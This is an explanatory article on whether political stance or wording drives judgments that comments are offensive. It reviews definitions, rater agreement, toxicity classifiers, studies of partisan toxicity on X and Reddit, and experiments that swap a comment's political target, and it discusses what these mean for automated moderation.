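# Political stance and wording in judging comments offensive, and the problem for automated moderation

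## What it means to call a political comment offensive

Websites that host political discussion remove comments they judge offensive, and software now makes many of those judgments. The software is based on people's judgments of what is offensive, which differ partly because their politics differ. Researchers in political science, communication and computing have tried to measure how much a person's judgment depends on a comment's wording (its profanity, slurs, insults and tone) and how much on its political stance. If stance matters a great deal, software based on these judgments could remove more comments from one political side than from the other.

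Suppose a reader who supports a carbon tax finds two comments under a news story about it. One reads, "About damn time. Tax the shit out of coal." The other reads, "I have every sympathy for the people who support this tax, but most of them have never had to balance a household budget, and they should leave the decision to those who have." The first is vulgar but agrees with the reader, while the second has no rude words but dismisses the reader's side as unfit to decide. Several definitions of "offensive" are in use, and which comment is offensive depends on the definition.

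### Offensive, uncivil, toxic and hateful

"Offensive" is the loosest of the four words. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) compares ChatGPT's judgments with those of paid online raters, both using the definition "contains hurtful, derogatory, or obscene comments". Under that definition, the first comment is more likely to count as offensive because of its profanity. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) instead defines offensive content as content that causes disgust or emotional discomfort in others, so severe but rational criticism can qualify. Under this definition, the second comment is more likely to count as offensive, at least for this reader.

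"Uncivil" comes from research on political communication, where it mostly describes wording. In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini explains that removing the vulgar word or the name-calling makes an uncivil comment civil without changing its substance. "Tax coal heavily, it's about time" makes the same point as the vulgar original. The polite comment has no such wording to remove. Rossini calls a comment "intolerant" when the problem is its substance, because it attacks people's rights or demeans a group. One of Rossini's examples, that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, is worded civilly. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to 2,030 internet memes in *Beyond Hate* and found that 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant. Other scholars doubt that incivility is a property of words at all. In *Incivility Does Not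 Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia treat it as a reader's perception that a comment breaches politeness and that the breach is inappropriate.

"Toxic" became a common term through Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its closing date as 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make somebody leave the conversation. This definition both describes the comment and predicts how readers will react, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the prediction is often wrong. They cite an experiment in which people spent less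 time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. The same post can repel some readers and attract others, so a definition that assumes one effect on everybody wrongly treats readers' reactions as a property of the text.

Platforms define hateful speech by whom it attacks. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits direct attacks on people on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Political affiliation is not on the list, and neither concepts nor institutions count as people, so "Democrats are morons" and "the Republican Party is a disease" both fall outside this policy. Meta also protects migrants from the most severe attacks but allows criticism of immigration policy. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* also defines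 the term by protected groups. Researchers often define it more broadly. The definition of "hateful" in *"HOT" ChatGPT* covers comments that express hatred towards "a targeted group" or aim to humiliate its members. It does not list which groups count, so a rater could reasonably apply it to a political party.

Researchers do not agree on how terms such as "offensive", "abusive" and "toxic" relate to each other. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares 23 papers and finds contradictions even about which term includes which. One paper treats toxicity as a kind of offensive speech, while another does the reverse. Some projects merge the categories. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen datasets by relabelling "offensive" and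 "abusive" comments as "hate", which it acknowledges is a simplification.

Results depend on which word a study uses, such as "toxic" or "uncivil". Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, found toxicity models inadequate for measuring incivility in news. Hartmann and colleagues report a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's toxicity scores, at the best possible cut-off, reached an F1 of only 0.33 against human judgments of political incivility. (F1 combines the share of a tool's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds; a perfect tool scores 1.) An experiment that shows partisans disagreeing about what is "uncivil" is therefore weak evidence about what they would call "hateful", and weaker still about what a platform would remove.

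### Wording, target, stance and author

Whichever term a questionnaire uses, a reader may object to a comment's wording, its target or its stance. The target is the person, party or group the comment attacks. The stance is the political position or side the comment expresses, openly or by implication. Invented comments on the carbon tax show how these vary.

| Comment | Wording | Target | Stance on the tax |
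|---|---|---|---|
| "Tax the shit out of coal." | vulgar | no person or group | for |
| "This tax will raise heating bills, so I oppose it." | polite | none | against |
| "Its supporters should leave the decision to people who can budget." | polite | supporters | against |
| "Its opponents are idiots." | insulting | opponents | for |
| "I back this tax, but most of its supporters are frauds." | insulting | supporters | for |

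Target and stance usually coincide, since people who attack the supporters of a policy tend to oppose it. The last comment in the table separates them because an ally attacks the reader's own camp. A reader who is offended by it but not by the heating-bill comment is reacting to an insult aimed at their own side. A reader who is offended by the heating-bill comment is reacting to its stance, because it contains nothing else to object to. Most real comments don't separate these factors so clearly. If a supporter of the tax takes offence at "its supporters are idiots", the insult, the attack on the reader's camp and the opposing position could each explain the reaction, and a single rating doesn't show which of them did.

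A fourth influence, the comment's author, lies outside the text. Vargiu and colleagues showed 1,884 American respondents tweets by invented election candidates, each ending in an insult or ridicule aimed at the opposing party. The candidate was a Democrat, a Republican or of undisclosed party. On a 0–100 scale of perceived incivility, respondents rated attacks from their own party 2.68 points lower than attacks from an undisclosed source, and attacks from the other party 3.93 points higher. The total gap of 6.6 points is modest relative to the ratings' standard deviation of about 23, and the result was not among the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. It also combines the effect of the author's party with that of the target's party. Because every candidate attacked the opposing party, respondents who learned that the author was a Republican also learned that the target was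 the Democrats.

### From raters to removal

Moderation systems turn opinions like these into decisions in several steps, beginning with raters, who judge comments for research or training data. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset of 100,000 Wikipedia discussion comments from a project that also fed into Perspective. Ten online workers judged each comment on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". A comment was "toxic" if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". Because the definition refers to the rater's own reaction, a rater who would leave a discussion over a polite but hostile comment has some grounds for rating it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that under Perspective's rating scheme either rudeness or likely departure was enough for a toxic label, although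 Jigsaw's public definition requires both.

Next, the raters' verdicts are combined into a label, the single verdict stored for each comment, usually by majority vote. Voting can magnify a small imbalance among raters. If three of five raters are on the left and two are on the right, and each flags only polite attacks on their own side, every polite attack on the left gets three votes and is labeled "offensive", while those on the right get two and pass. Storing the average verdict would preserve the disagreement, with scores of 0.6 for attacks on the left and 0.4 for attacks on the right.

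A program called a classifier then learns statistical links between the text of comments and their labels, and uses those links to score new comments. Perspective scored a comment's text alone, with no information about who wrote it, whom it addressed or what came before.

Platforms increasingly have a large language model read a written policy and apply it directly instead. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that work this way, using a policy the developer supplies at the time of use. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would cut back on contractors and rely on more advanced AI systems. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had taken over half of the company's human review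 requests by March or soon after, and that Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

This approach still relies on human judgments. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the system. On YouTube, human reviewers check what the automated systems flag, and Google's *Featured policies* page says that their decisions are then used in training. Someone also has to write the policy that defines what counts as an offence.

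The last step is to choose a threshold. If a site removes everything that scores 0.7 or more, a comment at 0.69 stays up. Hartmann and colleagues document that researchers who used Perspective often chose thresholds ad hoc. A score of 0.7 never meant that 70% of readers would object, because Jigsaw had normalised the scores on a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in most comment sections.

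### How much do raters agree?

Everything after the first step depends on how far raters agree, and the plain percentage of agreement can flatter them. When most comments are harmless, two raters who hand out verdicts at random will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck. Suppose Anna and Ben judge the same 100 comments:

| | Ben: offensive | Ben: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
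| **Anna: offensive** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Anna: not offensive** | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 75 = 80 comments, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 15% of comments offensive. If they did so at random, both would say "offensive" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and both would say "not offensive" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which makes an expected agreement of 0.745. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that chance left available:

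κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.055 / 0.255 ≈ 0.22

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so 0.22 is poor. If the 80 agreements had been split evenly between "offensive" and "not offensive", with the same 20 disagreements, expected agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.6. Kappa is also lower than raw agreement in real data. When Herrmann and colleagues had memes rated for incivility, one expert and a trained non-expert agreed on 71% of them, with a kappa of 0.39. The two experts agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.77.

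Kappa measures how much raters disagree, but not why. Suppose Anna is on the left and Ben is on the right, the ten comments only Anna flagged all mock the left, and the ten only Ben flagged all mock the right. Kappa is 0.22, and it would still be 0.22 if the twenty disagreements were careless slips with no political pattern. To distinguish a political divide from noise, a researcher has to know the raters' politics and the comments' targets.

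### The argument for political bias

The concern about automated moderation of political comments rests on a chain of claims:

1. Raters respond to stance. Of two comments with equivalent wording, they are readier to call offensive the one that opposes their own side.
2. Labels carry that response. It survives the vote or the averaging that turns many verdicts into one.
3. Models learn it, either from the labels or, in the case of language models, from whatever else shaped their judgment.
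4. So moderation treats political sides unequally.

Each premise needs its own test, because each can fail while the others hold. The first fails if raters who seem to object to a comment's stance are actually reacting to insults or to attacks on their own side. The second fails if left-wing and right-wing raters are equally numerous and equally quick to take offense, so that their reactions cancel out.

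The third can fail because a classifier may learn only the broad patterns in its raters' judgments. Binns and colleagues found something similar with gender. The women in their data rated comments slightly less toxic than the men did, yet classifiers trained on women's ratings performed almost identically to those trained on men's. Classifiers trained on women's ratings caught 43% of the comments that women had labelled toxic and 47% of those that men had, while those trained on men's ratings caught 42% and 46%. Binns and colleagues also hold that no classifier can be neutral, since every one enforces somebody's idea of acceptable speech. That may well be true, but that idea need not lean left or right.

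Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could matter very little in practice. A stance effect of a few hundredths of a point changes the outcome only for comments near the threshold. The conclusion can also be true when the premises are false. If one side's supporters swear more, a filter that responds only to profanity will remove more of their comments, though whether that counts as bias is a separate dispute.

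## How an author's political side shows in a comment

Raters can respond to a comment's stance only if they can tell what it is, and authors often leave them to work it out. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of comment sections on divisive issues, found that fewer than one in five comments on an average post gave a reason for the author's position, and fewer than half were civil. Readers therefore infer the author's side from smaller signs, some of which are also part of the wording.

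### Signs of a side

The most obvious sign of a comment author's political side is whom the comment attacks. Someone who calls Joe Biden senile probably doesn't vote Democratic, though a left-wing critic who wants a more radical candidate might say the same thing. Slogans and hashtags such as #VoteBlue2020 are more direct signs because supporters use them to declare a side, but opponents sometimes use them mockingly.

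The name an author chooses for something can also hint at their politics. "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" refer to the same people, and "estate tax" and "death tax" to the same tax. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, call the shared reference denotation and the political slant connotation. They report that popular language models of the time entangled the two in a single representation, so the representation of "death tax" combined the topic with the slant.

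Authors can also take a contested claim for granted. "When will the mayor stop lying?" presupposes that the mayor lies, and linguists call the word "stop" the trigger of this presupposition. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (2024) cites experiments in which people tended to process presupposed content without attending to its details. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, describe research on Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly did not challenge the implied claim that the Left would open the borders, but resisted it when pilot versions stated it outright.

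Readers don't always find the same hidden argument. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets about immigration and covid. Their agreement was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like Cohen's kappa. Some authors want only part of the audience to understand them, and they may use a dogwhistle. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) defines this as coded language that wins support from one group without provoking opposition from others. A rater who doesn't know the code may see no political stance in the comment.

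A single post can reveal little about its author's political side. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven language models, none newer than early 2025, read 200 posts from an old political forum whose members had declared their affiliations. The models named the author's side correctly 34% to 42.5% of the time from the post alone, and 53.5% to 74% of the time when they also had a summary of the author's other posts. They could answer "unknown", which probably explains why the first scores were below 50%. Newer models may do better, but many forum posts contain few clues.

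### Three comments taken apart

The first comment below is invented. The second is an example of ambiguity from Sucu and colleagues, and the third is a tweet that Grimminger and Klinger collected for *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021).

| Comment | Wording | Signs of stance |
|---|---|---|
| "When will the governor stop handing our money to illegal aliens?" | no profanity; a loaded name | the target, the name and the presupposition |
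| "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" | polite if sincere, scornful if sarcastic | "for the rich", and sarcasm if the reader hears it |
| "He's a badass!!! #Trump2020 #Suckit #Winning" | vulgar | the campaign hashtag |

In the Trump tweet, the political stance and the wording can be changed independently. Without "badass" and "#Suckit" it still supports Trump, and with a Biden hashtag it would be just as vulgar. Reading the tax comment as sarcastic changes both the author's stance, from support for the tax cut to opposition, and the tone, from pleased to scornful. In the first comment, replacing "illegal aliens" with "undocumented workers" makes the comment milder and also less recognisably right-wing. A rater who objects to the original may object to the demeaning name or to the opposition to spending on immigrants, and no edit to that phrase will cleanly separate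 the two.

### Stance as a shortcut for offence

In campaign tweets, at least, stance is easier to detect than offence. Grimminger and Klinger sampled 3,000 tweets from the weeks around the 2020 US presidential election. Annotators marked each tweet's stance towards Trump and Biden, and whether it was hateful or offensive, which included name-calling such as "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon". On the first hundred tweets, two students agreed well about stance, with a kappa of 0.83 for Trump and 0.81 for Biden, but their kappa for offence was −0.02, no better than chance. Agreement on offence rose to 0.73 in the third round, after they had discussed their disagreements and expanded the guidelines. One of the students then applied those guidelines to the final dataset alone.

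Grimminger and Klinger trained BERT, a language model of the period, on 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. It detected support for Trump with an F1 of 0.89 and support for Biden with 0.91, but hateful or offensive tweets with only 0.53. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P), the share of flags that are right, and recall (R), the share of true cases found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For offensive tweets, the classifier's precision was 0.52 and its recall 0.54, so its F1 score was 2 × 0.52 × 0.54 / 1.06 ≈ 0.53. If the 600 test tweets had the same share of offensive tweets as the whole dataset, about 70 were offensive. The classifier would have caught 38 of them, missed 32 and wrongly flagged 35 tweets that were not offensive.

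Part of the gap between the stance and offence scores comes from the data. The search terms included campaign hashtags, which made support easy to spot. Supportive tweets were also far more common than offensive ones, and classifiers usually do worse on rare categories. Opposition to Biden was about as rare as offence (13% of tweets against 12%), and its F1 was only 0.64. The 0.53 for offence is also an early result from a small training set. In *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion* (2023), an existing toxicity classifier reached 0.90 against human labels on tweets about abortion, but a hate-speech classifier reached only 0.66.

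Stance is easier to detect than offence, so if the two are correlated in a classifier's training data, the classifier can use stance as a shortcut for predicting offence. They were correlated in this dataset, where 26.7% of tweets against Biden were labelled offensive, compared with 18.5% of those against Trump and 3.1% of those neutral about Biden. The word "sleepy", from Trump's nickname for Biden, was one of the ten words most typical of offensive tweets and one of the ten most typical of tweets against Biden.

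A program that flagged every tweet against Biden, regardless of wording, would flag 404 tweets and catch 108 of the 352 offensive ones, for an F1 of 0.29. Flagging 404 tweets at random would give an F1 of about 0.13. A classifier that learned to associate opposition to Biden with offensiveness would be more likely to flag polite criticism of Biden than polite criticism of Trump.

Grimminger and Klinger did not test whether their classifier did this. The few errors they print suggest that it relied on vulgar words instead. It flagged the "badass" tweet, which the annotator considered harmless, and missed a tweet likening the Democrats to the Nazis, which it would have been more likely to catch if it had treated opposition to Biden as a sign of offence. The link between stance and offence may also be partly due to how they collected the tweets. Their search terms included "Sleepy Joe" and "Phony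 Kamala" but no insulting nickname for Trump, so the dataset probably overstates how often Biden's critics were offensive.

### Left, right and neutral posts in 2024

Two much larger studies examined posts on X from the 2024 US election. Both drew on the same keyword-based collection, so their samples are not independent. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, used 726,566 original posts from the five weeks around election day, excluding replies and reposts. A small language model labelled each post left, right or neutral from its text, with an F1 of 0.80 against human labels. A post counted as toxic if OpenAI's moderation model flagged it for any category of harm, such as harassment, hate or violence. Cao and colleagues do not report checking these toxicity labels against human judgments.

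The moderation model flagged 18.9% of left-leaning posts, 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral ones. The labelling makes some of this roughly fivefold gap between partisan and neutral posts inevitable, so the gap is weaker evidence that partisanship makes people hostile than it first appears. "Harris is a crook" reads as right-leaning because of whom it insults. Few attacks on politicians can therefore end up in the neutral group, which includes informational posts and those with no clear leaning.

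The gap between left and right depended heavily on the issue:

| Issue | Left-leaning posts flagged | Right-leaning posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| Racial and gender inequality | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| Foreign policy | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| Immigration | 18.5% | 36.8% |
| Abortion | 17.5% | 34.0% |
| Economy | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Climate change | 4.9% | 12.1% |

A post's topic mattered more than its political side. The model flagged right-leaning posts on violent crime about seven times as often as right-leaning posts on the economy, whereas the overall gap between right and left was 2.5 percentage points. Some of the difference between topics reflects subject matter rather than hostility. Cao and colleagues warn that such models may not reliably distinguish describing violence from attacking somebody, so a post about a murder can count as toxic without insulting anyone.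 This could also widen the left-right gap on immigration if right-leaning posts on immigration describe crimes more often.

### Replies to the other side

Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, looked at whom people were talking to. Their sample contained 261,501 original posts and 2,415,781 direct replies. GPT-4o-mini sorted posts and repliers into Democratic, Republican and unsure, and two human coders labelled 384 posts and 384 replies to check it. Averaged over the three categories, F1 was 0.73 for posts and 0.81 for replies. Perspective supplied the toxicity scores, whose medians were:

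| | Democratic-leaning repliers | Republican-leaning repliers |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to Democratic posts | 0.156 | 0.237 |
| Replies to Republican posts | 0.263 | 0.164 |

Replies from both parties were more toxic towards the other side, but the toxicity scores overlap heavily. Singh and colleagues measure the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one group outscores a random item from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.16 for replies to Democratic posts and 0.19 for replies to Republican posts. Ignoring ties, a reply from the opposing party therefore scored as more toxic than a reply from the same party 58 to 60 times in 100. For original posts, the delta between Republican and Democratic authors was 0.014, so an author's party barely predicts how toxic a post will be.

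Replies to Democratic posts were nevertheless slightly more toxic overall, with a median toxicity of 0.199 against 0.178 for replies to Republican posts, mainly because more of them came from accounts that leaned toward the other party. Republican-leaning accounts wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democratic-leaning accounts wrote 29% of the replies to Republican posts.

These results are somewhat circular. The instructions for classifying repliers listed an "angry at Democrats" tone as a sign of a Republican, and anger at Republicans as a sign of a Democrat. An angry reply to a Democratic post was therefore more likely to count as cross-party because it was angry. The model also saw each replier's profile, and Singh and colleagues took a majority vote over all of an account's replies, which should reduce the problem. The human check doesn't remove it, since the coders may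 have relied on tone as well.

Other studies avoid this by identifying people's politics without reading their comments. Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries*, inferred it from which politicians a user retweeted, using a full day of Twitter posts from September 2022. In all nine countries, posts mentioning someone from the other side were more toxic than posts mentioning someone from the same side. Neither the left nor the right was consistently more toxic in these exchanges. Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter*, inferred politics from the accounts people followed, and also found more toxicity in cross-party replies in the United States. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (2024) found a small effect on Reddit, where comments between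 left- and right-leaning users were 4% to 7% more toxic than expected.

Comparisons of this kind probably understate hostility towards opponents, because a comment can attack someone other than the person it addresses. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) sampled 400 comments that Perspective had scored as toxic, all from Reddit exchanges between users on the same side. When the target was clear, the great majority attacked the other side.

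### Hostile authors or biased judgments?

The claim that ideology, more than wording, drives political comments can mean either that partisans write more hostile comments or that people and classifiers judge comments hostile because the comments are partisan. Moderators are unlikely to remove a polite partisan comment in the first case, but they might well remove it in the second.

There is good evidence that partisans write more hostile comments, though their ideology seems to explain little of the hostility. Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, studied how more than 6.3 million Reddit users commented in nonpolitical forums. Users who also commented in forums dominated by one political side were 0.26 standard deviations more toxic in nonpolitical forums than users who did not. For those who commented in both sides' forums, the difference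 was 0.54. It was nearly the same for users active only on the left (0.27) and only on the right (0.25). Taking part in partisan forums over time explained almost none of a person's toxicity elsewhere, so hostile people seem to seek out political arguments more than they become hostile through them.

Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked survey answers to posts and found that people more interested in politics wrote more hostile ones. The standardised association was 0.24 with Perspective's scores and 0.31 with their own measure, which scores posts by their closeness to the words "political" and "hate" and so may partly reflect political vocabulary. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) found that the relation between partisanship and toxicity in a conversation depended largely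 on the topic.

None of this tests whether comments seem hostile because they are partisan. The toxicity scores came from software, and people on each side wrote different comments. If right-leaning posts on abortion score higher, their wording may be harsher, or the software may give higher scores to similar wording from the right. Biased judgment is a serious possibility. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) found signs that raters' own politics affect what they find offensive. To find out whether stance alone makes a comment seem worse, researchers have to change the comment's political side while keeping the rest of the wording the same.

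## Experiments that keep the wording and change the political side

Changing one word can switch a comment's political side. "Supporters of the carbon tax are idiots" and "Opponents of the carbon tax are idiots" contain the same insult in the same tone. If supporters of the tax find the first more offensive and opponents find the second more offensive, the wording can't explain the difference. Such pairs rarely occur in real discussions, so researchers have to construct them.

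In a between-subjects experiment, researchers write a comment with a blank for the name of a side, and a random draw decides which name each participant sees. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, temperament and everything else that affects how people rate comments. The effect of attacking a reader's own side is then a subtraction:

effect = average rating with an own-side target − average rating with an other-side target

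Participants see only one version because anyone who saw both might notice the swap and give matching answers in order to seem fair.

In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of a post at once, such as the author's party, the author's gender and the topic, choosing each at random for every post. To estimate the effect of one feature, they compare the average rating of posts that have it with the average rating of posts that don't. This measures several influences on the same scale, although opposite reactions from different readers can cancel out in the average.

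Both designs work best with generic comments, because replacing a loaded term such as "illegal aliens" changes the wording as well as the political side. The comments in these experiments are therefore simpler than many that moderators see.

### The same comment about two camps

Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Partisan Bias of Perceived Incivility and its Political Consequences*, used a between-subjects design in Hong Kong, where politics had split into pro-establishment, pro-democracy and localist camps. Of the 1,207 people in their online survey, 587 identified with one of the three. Each of these partisans read a news story about Hong Kong's relationship with mainland China, followed by two comments that supposedly came from social media. Participants were randomly assigned comments that attacked either their own camp or an opposing one. Localists and pro-democracy supporters have similar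 politics, so the opposing camp for both groups was always the pro-establishment camp.

Liang and Zhang also randomised the wording. Some participants read two polite comments, such as one saying that a camp "has no evidence and thus the claim is not convincing". Others read one comment that accused the camp of lying and one that swore at it ("f**k your mother"). Only the camp's name differed between the own-side and other-side versions. Participants rated each comment on four seven-point scales: civil to uncivil, polite to impolite, necessary to unnecessary, and respectful to disrespectful. The average of the four ratings is the comment's perceived incivility, with 7 the most uncivil.

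An own-side target raised perceived incivility by 1.32 points, and rude wording raised it by 1.11. The statistical model adds these amounts to 2.79, its prediction for polite criticism of the other camp:

| | Attacks the other camp | Attacks the reader's own camp |
|---|---|---|
| Polite criticism | 2.79 | 2.79 + 1.32 = 4.11 |
| Accusation of lying and swearing | 2.79 + 1.11 = 3.90 | 2.79 + 1.32 + 1.11 = 5.22 |

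Polite criticism of the reader's own camp scored only 0.21 higher than abuse of the other camp. Each effect has a standard error of 0.10, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.14 and could easily be due to chance. The experiment does establish that the target mattered about as much as the wording.

The abuse score is also an average of a mild offence and a severe one. When Liang and Zhang analysed the two separately, the predicted scores for attacks on the other camp were 3.45 for accusing it of lying and 4.30 for swearing at it. Partisans therefore rated polite criticism of their own camp as more uncivil than calling their opponents liars, but about as uncivil as swearing at them.

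A second experiment, with 611 participants, gives stronger evidence that the target of a comment can matter more than its wording. It had no polite comments, and each participant read either swearing or accusations of lying. Comments scored 1.70 points higher when they targeted the reader's own side, and accusations of lying scored 0.94 points lower than swearing. The predicted score was 4.34 for swearing at the other side and 4.34 + 1.70 − 0.94 = 5.10 for accusing the reader's own side of lying. The difference of 0.76 is more than four times its standard error.

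In the first experiment, Liang and Zhang found no sign that the target's political side matters less when a comment is rude, even though almost everybody dislikes obscene abuse. The interaction term, which measures whether the effect of the target differs between polite and rude comments, was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.21. An own-side target made polite comments seem worse by roughly the same amount as rude ones, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest difference in either direction.

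The survey also included 620 people who identified with no camp, and their ratings fell between those of the two partisan groups. Compared with these neutral readers, partisans rated attacks on their own camp as more uncivil and attacks on the other camp as less uncivil. Partisans rated abuse of the other camp about as uncivil as neutral readers rated polite criticism.

These results show that the side a comment attacks affects how uncivil it seems, but they don't isolate the effect of the author's stance. Replacing one camp's name with another changes both the target and the side the author seems to be on. Even the polite comments criticised a camp, so the effect might have been much smaller for a comment that took a position without criticising anybody, such as "This tax will raise heating bills, so I oppose it".

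The scale may also have measured some disagreement. A loyal supporter could call criticism of their own side "unnecessary" without finding it rude. But answers to the four questions were very closely correlated, so the "unnecessary" question alone is unlikely to account for a gap of 1.32 points.

### Changing who speaks

Readers may also judge the same words differently depending on who wrote them. According to Liang and Zhang, Muddiman found in 2017 that people considered politicians from their own party less uncivil than politicians from the other party when both made the same uncivil statements.

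Gubitz (2022), in *Race, Gender, and the Politics of Incivility*, varied the speaker and target of uncivil statements in a conjoint experiment. Participants were more likely to call a statement uncivil when it targeted a member of their own party, a woman, or a Black American. The article's original abstract had the result for Black Americans backwards, and Gubitz later published a correction.

The experiment began as a chapter of Gubitz's (2021) dissertation, *Political incivility is a feature, not a bug*, which gives the sample as 450 White Americans. Gubitz reports that participants' judgments depended on the identities of the speaker and target, whatever type of incivility the statement contained. Participants with strongly racist attitudes saw less incivility in statements aimed at people of colour. Because all the participants were White, the experiment provides little evidence about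 how other Americans judge the same statements.

The dissertation also examines accusations of incivility in cable news coverage of protests from January 2009 to January 2021. Political figures were much more likely to call a protest uncivil if the other side had organised it, even after Gubitz accounted for what the protesters did. This wasn't an experiment, and protests in the same category can still differ. Gubitz suspects that political figures made many of these accusations in bad faith, to discredit opponents. Survey participants have less to gain from a strategic answer, but some may still use an incivility scale to show support for their side.

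Vargiu and colleagues found the 6.6-point gap between attacks by the respondent's own party and attacks by the other party in a conjoint experiment with invented election candidates. Party was only a control variable, and the researchers' registered hypotheses concerned other features of the candidate, the attack and the campaign. They thought people would find an insult less uncivil if they had reason to expect it, for example from a candidate with an aggressive image or in a campaign already full of insults.

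The experiment supported none of its hypotheses. It made no significant difference whether the candidate was a man or a woman, whether the candidate was an outsider, or whether the attack was retaliation or concerned a moral issue. Two features had the opposite of the predicted effect. Attacks by candidates who said they valued strength above kindness scored 4.24 points higher than attacks by candidates who put empathy first. Attacks in a campaign that a news agency had described as full of insults scored 3.56 points higher than those in a civil one. Vargiu and colleagues suggest that these descriptions may have made respondents more alert to aggression. Party mattered more than any feature the experiment was designed to test.

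Ratings also varied with respondents' authoritarian aggression, falling 1.86 points for each additional point on a seven-point measure. The predicted difference between the two ends of that measure is about 11 points, which is larger than the party gap. This is only a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign personality, but it suggests that two raters from the same party can disagree more than the average Democrat and Republican do.

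Vargiu and colleagues hold that incivility exists only as a perception. This follows largely from their definition, which depends on norms of politeness. Because those norms differ between people and settings, incivility must differ too. But something that depends on norms can still be stable and widely shared, as the rules of grammar are. The experiment can't show how much people agree about wording, because every attack in it contained an insult or ridicule. Researchers would have to compare mild messages with severe ones to measure that agreement.

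### When severity outweighs identity

Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, made that comparison with 1,390 people in Germany and 1,232 in the United States. In early 2019, each participant judged eight invented social media posts, giving 20,976 judgments. Each post was a reply to someone who had identified with or supported a group: women, Muslim immigrants, or the political left or right. The researchers varied the sender, the recipient and the type of attack, which was discrimination, vilification, insult or violence, each in a moderate and an extreme version. For example, a moderate insult called the group "dumb", and an extreme one called its members "stupid animals".

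Participants rated how offensive and how hateful each post was. The two ratings were strongly correlated, and Munzert and colleagues focus on hatefulness, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Replacing moderate discrimination with extreme violence raised perceived hatefulness by 42 points. Posts against Muslim immigrants scored 7 points higher than posts against conservatives, and posts against women scored 4 points higher. The identities of the sender and the recipient made almost no difference on average.

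This is good evidence that people of different political views share a sense of how severe a comment is, but weaker evidence against political bias, because an average across all readers can hide it. Suppose left-wing readers rate attacks on a left-wing recipient 10 points more offensive than attacks on a right-wing one, and right-wing readers do the reverse. If there are equal numbers of both, the recipient's politics has no effect on average, even though every reader is biased.

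Munzert and colleagues tested whether the effect of identity depended on the reader's politics. Participants found an attack relatively more hateful when they shared the recipient's ideology but not the sender's. The model predicted a 10-point difference between left-wing and right-wing participants who judged the same combination of sender and recipient (95% confidence interval 3 to 16). The effect was larger in the United States and not statistically significant in Germany. This 10-point partisan bias is much smaller than the 42-point effect of severity.

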